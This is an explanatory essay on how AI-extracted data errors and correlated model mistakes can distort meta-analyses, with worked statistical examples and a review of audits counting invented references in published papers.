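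Two projects should provide better evidence. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial comparing AI-assisted extraction with the human method that Cochrane requires for outcome data. The second project is Cochrane's test of AI tools in its own reviews. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a design borrowed from drug trials, in which several tools share one human-only control group. The researchers can add and remove tools during the study, so the results need not be limited to models that reviewers no longer use.

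## How one false value changes a pooled result

Two extraction sheets with the same error rate can lead to very different conclusions, depending on which cells are wrong. A mistyped publication year makes no difference to a meta-analysis, but a single wrong standard deviation can more than double the pooled estimate, even when every other number is right.

### How a meta-analysis weights its trials

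The usual effect size for trials that measure an outcome on different scales is the standardised mean difference, d, where M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / SD

*Misuse of Standardization to Meta-analyze Differences in Means* (Hopkins and Rowlands, 2024) says that this standard deviation should describe how much people differ from one another. A standard error can't replace it.

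If the groups contain n₁ and n₂ people, the variance of d (its standard error squared) is approximately:

v = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ × n₂) + d² / (2 × (n₁ + n₂))

The first term depends only on the size of the trial and is usually much the larger of the two. Inverse-variance weighting then gives each trial a weight of w = 1/v. The pooled estimate and its standard error are:

pooled d = Σ(w × d) / Σw

standard error = 1 / √Σw

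This is the fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the trials estimate one true effect. The random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between trials. It adds an estimate of the variance between trials, τ², to every trial's v before calculating the weights, which makes the weights more equal.

Analysts measure disagreement between trials, or heterogeneity, with two related statistics:

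Q = Σ w × (d − pooled d)²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of trials. If they differ only by chance, Q averages k − 1. I² is roughly the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain, and analysts set it to zero when the formula gives a negative number. One common estimate of τ² also starts from Q:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw² / Σw)

### One standard error in the wrong column

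Suppose five trials each have 100 people per arm, a difference of 2 points between the averages and a standard deviation of 10. Each effect size is 2/10 = 0.2, each variance is 0.0201 and each weight is 49.8. Because the effect sizes are identical, the pooled estimate is also 0.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.32.

One paper's table gives standard errors instead of standard deviations. The standard error in each arm is 10/√100 = 1, and an AI tool enters the 1 as the standard deviation. The trial's effect size becomes 2/1 = 2.0. The d² term raises its variance to 0.03, which lowers the trial's weight to 33.3.

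The four correct trials contribute 4 × 49.8 × 0.2 = 39.8 to the weighted sum. The false one contributes 33.3 × 2.0 = 66.7, more than the other four together, although it has only a seventh of the total weight. Dividing the sum of 106.5 by the total weight of 232.3 gives a fixed-effect estimate of 0.46.

In the random-effects model, Q is 92.5 and τ² is 0.48. Because τ² is so much larger than any trial's own variance, all five weights are close to 2. The pooled result, 0.55, is almost the plain average of four values of 0.2 and one of 2.0.

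| | Correct data | One standard error entered as a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size in the affected trial | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Fixed-effect estimate (95% interval) | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.59) |
| Random-effects estimate (95% interval) | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) | 0.55 (−0.07 to 1.17) |
| Q | 0 | 92.5 |
| I² | 0% | 96% |

The fixed-effect interval is narrow, excludes the true value and would lead a guideline panel to think the treatment works more than twice as well as it does. The random-effects interval includes zero, so a team using that model would report a larger effect that is no longer statistically significant, although all five trials had found exactly the same benefit.

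### What the heterogeneity statistics miss

An I² of 96% should prompt the team to recheck the papers, starting with the one whose effect is recorded as 2.0 when the other four are 0.2. Leaving out one trial at a time would also expose the error, because the estimate returns to 0.20 when the trial with the false value is removed. But heterogeneity can also come from real differences between trials, such as different doses or sicker patients, and a team in a hurry may settle for one of those explanations.

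Leaving out one trial at a time works less well when there is more than one error. If two of the five trials have the same mistake, the fixed-effect estimate is 0.76, and it is still 0.53 after the team removes either of them. If all five papers report standard errors and the tool misreads every one, each effect size is 2.0 and Q is zero, so the results appear perfectly consistent even though the effect is ten times too large.

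Small errors in the same direction are harder to notice because the result looks plausible. Suppose the true averages are 32 and 30 in every trial, and a tool reads all the treated bars as 33, an error of only 3%. Every effect size rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and so does the pooled estimate. Q stays at zero. In real data the trials would scatter around their average by chance, but adding the same amount to each would leave the scatter almost unchanged.

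The choice of effect size also determines whether an error is visible. If all the trials use the same scale, analysts often pool the raw differences in points, and a trial's weight then depends directly on its standard error. Entering 1 instead of 10 as one trial's standard deviation leaves its difference at 2 points but multiplies its weight by 100, to 96% of the total. In this example the other trials also found 2 points, so the pooled difference and the heterogeneity statistics don't change. But the confidence interval shrinks from 0.8–3.2 points to 1.7–2.3, which makes the evidence seem far stronger than it is. If the trials had disagreed, the pooled difference would have been close to the one from the trial with the wrong standard deviation.

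Misread error bars cause the same problem on a smaller scale. In such an analysis, a trial's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the standard error. A tool that overreads the standard error by 20% therefore cuts the weight to 1/1.2², or about 69% of its correct value, and one that underreads it by 20% raises the weight to 156%. In the standardised analysis, a misreading barely affects the weight but does change the effect size. Overreading by 20% gives a standard deviation of 12 and an effect size of 0.17 instead of 0.20.

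These limits matter for the automated pipeline described in *meta-pipe* (2026). A language model extracts the data, and the pipeline checks whether values fall within expected ranges, pools them, and reruns the analysis without each trial in turn. Its developers acknowledge that it lacks the two independent extractors recommended by PRISMA 2020, the reporting guideline for systematic reviews, and that the model's confidence scores are uncalibrated. The reruns should catch one large error, but they would do little to reveal the same small error in every trial.

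### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Some misreadings are too high and others too low, so in a large meta-analysis they partly cancel. How far they cancel depends on whether they are independent. Suppose k equally weighted trials each have a typical reading error of s in their effect size, and the errors in any two trials have a correlation of ρ. The typical error in the pooled estimate is then:

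s × √((1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k)

With 20 trials and a typical error of 0.1 in each, the pooled estimate is off by about 0.02 if the errors are independent and by about 0.06 if their correlation is 0.3. With 100 trials, the pooled error falls to 0.01 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.055 if they are correlated.

The reported confidence interval doesn't account for correlated reading errors. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) notes that fixed-effect and random-effects models both assume independent data sources, and that the pooled standard error shrinks as studies are added. A large review with correlated errors can therefore report a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

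People make one-sided errors too. For example, mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation always exaggerates the effect. But different review teams have different habits and misread different tables. When two teams get different numbers from the same trials, a reader can see that one of them must be wrong.

Wide use of a single model could weaken that safeguard. If three teams give the same confusing table to the same model, all three may record the same false value, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A general tendency, such as reporting the nearest labelled tick, could also affect thousands of figures in unrelated fields. The errors wouldn't be identical everywhere, since teams use different prompts and a model's answers vary from run to run. Nobody seems to have measured this effect across published reviews. Researchers have, however, made several measurements of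 how often different models make the same mistakes, which matters because teams may hope to solve the problem by adding a second model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests shared errors won't disappear as models improve.

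In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by the same measure, so their errors were also correlated, but less strongly. People often disagree on the items, and the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 annotators, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

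Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models that judge true-or-false claims both accept a false one. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

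Using probes on models' activations, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models were each wrong on 10% of false claims, they would both be wrong on 4.2% of the claims with the first correlation and 3.3% with the second, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The actual rate of shared errors was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (9.8%), and with another type of probe it was slightly higher, because the models' individual error rates mattered more than their families.

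Data extraction differs from these tests because a wrong number can take many values, so two independent errors would rarely match. But only a few numbers in a paper are easily mistaken for the right one, such as the other arm's average, the total for the whole trial, or the standard error. Two recent studies let us check how often errors match.

In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 384 fields from eight papers on knee surgery. GPT was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.4 fields (25 × 21 / 384), but both were wrong on 15, which implies a correlation of about 0.63. The paper emphasises the models' complementary strengths and reports that at least one was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but its table of outcomes adds up to only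 88.3%. The correlation has three caveats: six of the 15 shared errors came from one paper, the two models may have given different wrong answers, and any mistake in the human reference standard would count as an error by both.

The other, larger study, *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026), compared four models on 22 items from each of 91 papers about AI in brain imaging. All four agreed on 910 items, and 14.2% of those answers didn't exactly match the experts'. Many were only worded differently, but 43 (4.7%) were still wrong after reviewers accepted answers with the same meaning. Each model was wrong on about 17–20% of items by that standard, so if their errors were independent, all four would have been wrong together on fewer than three items. Unanimous answers matched the experts' exactly 96.6% of the time for simple facts,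 but were right in only 8 of 21 cases for the most complex items.

Some of this overlap must come from items that people also find hard. Even so, a review team can't give agreement between two models the same weight as agreement between two careful people who worked separately.

### How human errors have changed published results

Published meta-analyses contained many extraction errors before AI tools existed, and researchers have measured how those errors affected the results. The largest such study, *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), checked 201 systematic reviews of treatments' side effects against their sources. The reviews contained 829 meta-analyses, with 10,386 entries for individual trials.

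The researchers couldn't reproduce the data for 17.0% of the trials. At least one of these problems appeared in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews. About half of the problems were numerical errors. One meta-analysis recorded 482 cases of heart failure in a trial that had reported 68, because someone had copied the number of patients who stopped treatment. In another 30%, the researchers couldn't tell where a number came from, so the rate of definite mistakes is probably lower than 17.0%.

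One in eight of the problems was a "zero assumption error", the study's term for reviewers entering zero cases of a side effect when the trial hadn't reported that side effect. Each such zero is an invented value supplied by a person. When the two arms are of similar size, false zeros make a treatment's harms look smaller or harder to detect.

Xu and colleagues were able to correct and rerun 288 of the meta-analyses. The effect changed by at least 20% in 12.8% of them and by at least 50% in 4.5%. It changed direction in ten (3.5%), and it gained or lost statistical significance in 19 (6.6%). Results for side effects are especially sensitive to errors because side effects are often rare. If two people die in one arm of a trial and one in the other, misreading the two as a one reduces the relative risk from 2 to 1.

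Errors in psychology have done less damage. In *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology* (Maassen, van Assen and colleagues, 2020), two people spent over 500 hours in total independently recalculating 500 effect sizes from 33 meta-analyses. They couldn't reproduce 224 of them. In 74 cases the recalculation gave a different answer, in 54 the original paper lacked the necessary information, and in 96 the meta-analysis didn't make clear what its authors had done. Two of the errors came from mistaking standard errors for standard deviations.

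Yet when Maassen and colleagues reran the meta-analyses with the sampled effects corrected, only 13 of the 33 changed notably, and none gained or lost statistical significance for its average effect. In one of the worst cases, correcting three of 11 effects reduced the pooled estimate from 0.35 to 0.23. The researchers attributed the small number of discrepancies mostly to their own lenient method. They kept the reported value when a paper lacked information, and chose the value closest to it when several were possible. They found no systematic bias. The recalculated effect was larger than the reported one in 162 cases and smaller in 165, so some of the error probably cancelled out.

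Other studies also found that errors are common, though they define them differently. Xu and colleagues cite Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007), who checked two randomly chosen trials in each of 27 meta-analyses and found an error in at least one of the two in 17 of them. In *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, newly extracted effect sizes matched the reported ones, on average, in 14 of 30 meta-analyses. *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* could reproduce or approximate 10 of 21 effect sizes in one meta-analysis of brain stimulation, 5 of 20 in the second and 1 of 6 in the third. The others could not be reproduced mostly because the methods sections didn't explain how the effect sizes had been calculated.

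Double extraction is the standard remedy, but the evidence for it here is weak. In the side-effects study, 83% of the reviews reported that two people had extracted the data. Reviews that reported double extraction or a check by a second author had about the same odds of error as the rest (odds ratio 0.9), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. A statement that two people extracted the data also doesn't show how independently they worked.

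Human error rates can be high without changing most conclusions, provided that the errors go in both directions and the meta-analysis isn't too small. An AI tool with the same error rate could do more damage if its errors were more one-sided, and an ordinary accuracy score wouldn't show the difference.

### Has an AI misreading changed a published meta-analysis?

None of these studies documents a case involving an AI assistant. That is weak evidence that there are none, because such cases would be hard to recognise. A standard error in the wrong column looks the same whether a person or an AI put it there, and if the authors didn't disclose their use of AI, a later checker would probably blame a person.

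The closest evidence comes from *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (Lu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which repeated a 2015 meta-analysis with AI-extracted data. The 2015 study asked whether intercropping, the practice of growing two crops in the same field, makes better use of land when the crops' growing periods overlap less. Six open AI models, each in three set-ups, extracted the data from 90 of its papers, and the researchers fitted the original statistical model to the results.

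In the human data from those 90 papers, the slope relating the two quantities was 0.29, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.41. In the simplest set-up, where each model received the paper and a single prompt, all six models' data gave a positive slope, and five of the slopes were statistically significant, but most were larger than the human one. The closest, 0.295, had a confidence interval that included zero, so a team relying on that model would have estimated the effect almost exactly but could not have ruled out that there was no effect. Set-ups with several steps or several agents were generally no better.

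This test was hard in some ways, because the models weren't the strongest available, some runs returned nothing for many papers, and intercropping trials report their results in complicated tables. But the researchers made it easier by matching the AI's records to the human ones before fitting the model, which removed extra rows that a real team would have had to notice for itself. Missing papers can also shift a result, even when nothing is misread. The human data from all 100 papers in the original study gave a slope of about 0.21, so leaving out ten papers had already raised it by more than a third.

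This evidence suggests that AI extraction can get the direction of an effect right but its size and certainty wrong. Guideline panels usually need all three, since a small benefit may not justify a drug's side effects or cost.

### From a bad trial to a guideline

Retracted trials show how false data can spread through systematic reviews, though journals retract papers for many reasons, including errors and fraud. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), known as the VITALITY study, started with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from them. Over a third of those reviews were published after a trial they included had been retracted.

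The researchers reran 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%, and changed in size by more than half in 15.7%. Small meta-analyses were the most vulnerable. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with ten trials as with twenty or more.

Removing a sound trial from a small meta-analysis can also change the result, because less evidence remains, so not all of these changes show that the data were false. About a quarter of the meta-analyses in the study contained trials that journals had retracted for reasons other than data problems, which allows a rough comparison. Removing those trials changed the direction in 8.0% of cases and the significance in 16.0%, compared with 8.5% and 15.7% for trials with data problems. The recorded reasons for retraction may be incomplete,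 but the similarity suggests that much of the change comes from losing a trial.

The researchers then looked for guidelines that had used the most seriously affected reviews, and found evidence from 68 such reviews in 157 guideline documents. The recommendations in those documents weren't necessarily wrong. Removing the retracted trials from one review of drugs for nausea after surgery reversed its comparison of two drugs, but the guideline that cited the review hadn't used that comparison. A 2019 infertility guideline that advised against a class of drugs drew on a review in which one retracted trial had reversed the result for the number of mature follicles. Doctors would care more about pregnancies, so the advice might have been the same with the correct figure.

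A fraudulent trial can affect every review that includes it, while a misreading of a sound trial normally affects only the review in which it occurs, unless other teams copy the data or use a model that makes the same mistake. But a misreading is less likely to be found. A retraction produces a public notice, and even then only 5% of the affected reviews issued a correction, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. A misreading gives no reason to retract the trial, so the error stays in the review until someone compares the extraction sheet with the paper.

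## What invented references show about unchecked AI output

Nobody has counted the false values that AI tools have put into published papers, because the only way to count them is to check the papers against their sources. Invented references, which cite works that don't exist, are much easier to count. They reach print in a similar way, when a tool produces something plausible and nobody checks it.

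### How to tell that a work doesn't exist

A reference gives a title, authors, a journal or conference, and often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for each article. Databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex list most scholarly works, so a program can look up every reference in a paper, whatever the subject. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a scan of one venue's papers at a cost of about four cents each.

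A failed lookup doesn't prove that a work is invented, though. The title may contain a typing error, or the work may be a thesis that no database lists. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects İlter's January report that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models couldn't be traced. After a reader's question, İlter repeated the audit and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

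The first version read the references from PDFs. Where a PDF had lost the space after a DOI, the program took the next words as part of the code, looked up a DOI that didn't exist and recorded a fault. It also treated scraps of tables as references. None of the 939 references it flagged was invented, and nine of the 13 invented references were in papers from which it had extracted nothing. The new rate is uncertain too. İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08–0.25%, but that calculation treats each reference as independent, and 11 of the 13 came from two papers.

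### An estimate from 111 million references

In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives, but did not judge references individually. Three of the archives hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical papers, and the researchers sampled 10% of its recent ones.

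They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A search of Google Scholar cleared some of those. The share that remained was fairly stable until late 2022, since typing errors and obscure sources are nothing new, and then it rose. Zhao and colleagues count only the rise, which they estimate with a regression. In simplified form:

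invented references (%) = unmatched references now (%) − unmatched references before 2023 (%)

This subtraction removes a constant fault, such as a program that always garbles the same kind of DOI, but not one that grows over time. If authors had started citing more works that the databases miss, the method would count the increase as invented references.

By August 2025, an estimated 1.91% of references on SSRN were invented, compared with 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references across the four archives, which assumes that the trend continued after the data end in August. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where a sample is used to represent the full archive.

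Invented references were most common in the social sciences and computer science. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. Together with the timing, this is good evidence that language models caused most of the rise, though the method can't show where any particular reference came from.

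These totals come mostly from many papers with a few unmatched references each. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1. Small teams and less experienced authors had higher rates of unmatched references. Last authors on affected papers had published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, depending on the archive.

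Models seem to credit invented references to prominent researchers. When a name in an invented reference matched a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications than the people credited in real references from the same month and field.

Screening removed few of these references. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in submissions that arXiv moderators rejected as in those they accepted. But moderation isn't designed to audit reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references survived to publication. Rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

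The total is probably too low in one respect. The audit accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented work that enough authors copied would pass. Invented works have begun to appear there. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent conference paper that more than one real paper had cited.

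### The Lancet letter

Maxim Topaz, who develops healthcare AI at Columbia University, started counting invented references after nearly publishing one. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot used to polish a commentary had inserted a reference to a work that didn't exist. Topaz knew that such tools invent things and had checked all the references, but missed the invented one until the journal's editor queried it. "If this is happening to me, an AI expert, what happens to other people?" Topaz asked Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*.

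In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported an audit of nearly 2.5 million open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes the method. A program compared each reference with the database record for its identifier, filtered out likely false alarms, and searched four databases for the remaining mismatches. A reference counted as an ordinary error if the work turned up under a different identifier, and as invented if it turned up nowhere. The program's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as invented may be real.

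The letter reports 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. News reports often mix up two measures of the increase, but Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, distinguishes between them.

| Period | Papers with an invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

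The letter's headline figure, a rise of more than twelvefold, refers to the right-hand column. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

Review articles had a rate 57% higher than other papers, 16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000. These figures probably count papers with at least one invented reference, although the interview with Topaz presents them as numbers of invented references. Across all papers, 11.4 per 10,000 had an invented reference, which fits the two rates if about one paper in eight was a review. The total number of invented references was 16.4 per 10,000 papers, which would fit only if nearly every paper was a review. Reviews also cite more works than other papers do, so each reference in a review may be no more likely to be invented.

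At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. This is weak evidence of how publishers respond when they learn of a problem, because many of the papers were only months old and in most cases nobody may have told the publisher. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. In one paper on surgery, however, 18 of the 30 checked references were invented.

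Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is more than 25 times as high. Papers in their PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 per 10,000 papers a few months later.

Much of the gap must come from what the Lancet audit left out. It covered only references with a PubMed identifier, about 97 million of 126 million, as Practical Neurology notes. A work that doesn't exist has no such identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if a person or a publisher's software had attached another work's identifier to it. The validation also measured how many flagged references were invented, but not how many invented ones the program missed. The Lancet figures are best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate covers much more of the problem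 but depends on the assumption that ordinary errors stayed constant.

### Counts from computing conferences

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three leading language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Their program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. After checking by hand, the researchers confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. That is one in ten of the flagged papers, but the share rose to 77% among papers with at least four flagged references. The count of 295 is a minimum because the search concentrated on references that mentioned those conferences or arXiv.

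For *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a team of 16 spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references from eight AI and security venues. They confirmed 739 as invalid, in 604 papers. The results also show that untraceable references existed before chatbots. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one, compared with 1.61% in 2025.

The best-known count comes from NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 accepted papers and listed 100 invented references in 53 of them (51 elsewhere on the page). GPTZero sells the detection tool they used, and Fortune (2026) reports that another conference, ICLR, has hired the company to check submissions, so it gains from publicity about the problem. But anyone can look up the references on its list, and a separate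 audit by Russinovich and colleagues found more invented references at the same conference.

| Audit | Papers | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Xu, Qiu and colleagues | Eight AI and security venues | 0.89% in 2020–24, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | about 5%, with at least two each |
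| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

The higher NeurIPS figure is about five times the lower one, even though it leaves out papers with a single invented reference. Part of the reason is that GPTZero says it found hundreds of cases but published 100 that it had confirmed. Russinovich and colleagues count "likely" cases from an automated pipeline, including real works with badly wrong author lists. Given İlter's experience, the 5% could be somewhat too high, while the 1.1% is almost certainly too low.

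Smaller studies found rates in the same range. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found untraceable references in up to 6% of papers at some computing venues in 2025, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found invented references in 2.3% of papers at a 2026 conference on computing education.

### What the invented references look like

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's 100 references by their most obvious fault.

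| Category | What is wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Title, authors, venue and identifier are all invented | 66% |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details are mixed | 27% |
| Identifier hijacking | The identifier belongs to a different work | 4% |
| Placeholder | Unfinished text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname" | 2% |
| Semantic hallucination | The title suits the field, but no such work exists | 1% |

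The categories overlap, and Ansari coded all the references alone. A total fabrication almost always has a plausible title too, which explains why semantic hallucination was the main fault in only one case but a secondary one in 63. Identifier hijacking was a secondary fault in another 29, so about a third of the references had a real identifier that led to the wrong work. Some of these can't be total fabrications by Ansari's own definition, which also requires an invented identifier.

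İlter found, by contrast, that nine of the 13 invented references in the survey papers recombined parts of real works, and two of those had the correct arXiv number for the work they distorted. One cited the well-known paper Self-Refine with the right number but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only checks whether the identifier works would have accepted it.

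A wholly invented reference is like an invented data reading, and a reference to a real work with altered details is like a misread one. But unlike with data readings, a reader can discover either kind of false reference from the reference alone.

Some false references reach a paper without the author asking a model for one. Ansari traced one NeurIPS reference to the first version of a 2024 preprint and suggested that a model had learned it there. The preprint appears to be an earlier version of the same paper, so the authors may have reused their own reference list. In the GHOSTCITE survey, 41.5% of the authors admitted to copying formatted references without checking them.

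### Real references that don't support the claim

All these audits check only whether a cited work exists, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues describe citing real works for claims they don't make as more common than inventing references, and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, made a similar criticism of the Lancet audit to Retraction Watch, calling invented references the "tip of the iceberg". He also objected that the audit gave equal weight to references that matter to a paper's conclusions and those that don't.

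People have studied unsupported citations by hand for decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources they cited. It estimated that 25.4% of the statements misrepresented their source and that 11.9% did so seriously. The studies' results varied widely, but even the lowest estimate for all errors was 6.7%. A later review by the same researchers, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), included 46 studies covering 32,000 quotations and references.

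As with extraction sheets, the error rate depends on the denominator. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, points out that most studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although one reference can support several statements. Dividing by the number of statements checked gave a lower rate.

Rates of inaccurate citation also vary widely between papers. In *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature*, a laboratory checked how others had cited its work. It judged 70% of the citations of one paper on folic acid to be inaccurate, and many of these gave an incorrect or opposite finding. The rate for 19 of its other papers was 12.3%. Researchers may judge descriptions of their own work harshly, but that bias should affect all 20 papers.

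Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are invented. A serious misquotation rate of 11.9% is about 44 times as high, though the two figures have different units and come from different years, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, invented references, which a computer can count, seem to be much rarer than serious misquotations, which a person has to open the source to find. The older of these studies describe human mistakes from before chatbots, and they don't show whether AI tools have made misquotation more or less common.

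### From references to data values

A false data reading is a kind of misquotation, so studies of misquotation are a closer comparison than counts of invented references. But invented references add evidence about checking. When one appears in print, the authors can't have opened the cited work, because it doesn't exist, and nobody who handled the paper afterwards caught the error.

The published rate of any AI error is the product of three things:

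published rate = share of items taken from AI × share of those that are false × share of the false ones that nobody catches

The audits measure only the left-hand side of the equation. For references, experiments roughly indicate the middle factor on the right. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for literature reviews on three mental disorders and found that 19.9% of its 176 citations were invented. The share was 6% for depression and about 28% for the other two, which are less familiar. In the GHOSTCITE tests, 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations.

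Suppose authors' AI tools invent 20% of the references they supply. A published rate of 0.27% invented references would then mean that about 1.35% of all references (0.27 / 0.20) came from a tool and were published without an effective check. For each invented reference, there would be four real ones that nobody had properly checked either. If newer tools invent only 2%, the same published rate would imply that 13.5% of references had gone unchecked. There can therefore be a lot of unchecked output even when the rate of invented references is low, and the same rate implies more of it as tools become more accurate.

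None of this gives a rate for false values, because all three factors may differ. Fewer people may use AI to extract data than to write. An extraction tool is given the paper, whereas a chatbot asked for references may be working from memory, so the extraction tool should invent less. Many review teams also have a second person check the extracted data, while authors often paste in references without checking them. For these reasons, I would expect fewer false values than invented references.

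Other differences point the opposite way. Tools misread and omit values much more often than they invent them, but most citation audits look only for works that don't exist, so they count nothing comparable to a misread value. Values are also harder to check than references. A checker can look up a reference in a public database, but no registry lists the standard deviations in published trials, so the checker has to find the right table or figure in the right paper and compare. A real reference attached to a false value also makes the value look better supported than it is.

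Retraction Watch's article on the Lancet letter, for example, gives the number of invented references as 4,406, while the letter's figure is 4,046. The error looks like two swapped digits, and nothing suggests that AI caused it. The letter exists and the article identifies it correctly, so every audit described here would pass the citation. A reader can find the error only by comparing the two numbers.

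The rates of invented references and false values could also diverge. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, a librarian's account of newer search tools, describes how the model writes only a code for each source it has retrieved, and ordinary software then checks the code and fills in the real title and authors. This nearly eliminates invented references, but the model can still misstate what the source says. If such tools spread, the rate of invented references could fall close to zero while the rate of false values stayed the same or rose, as people came to trust the tools more.

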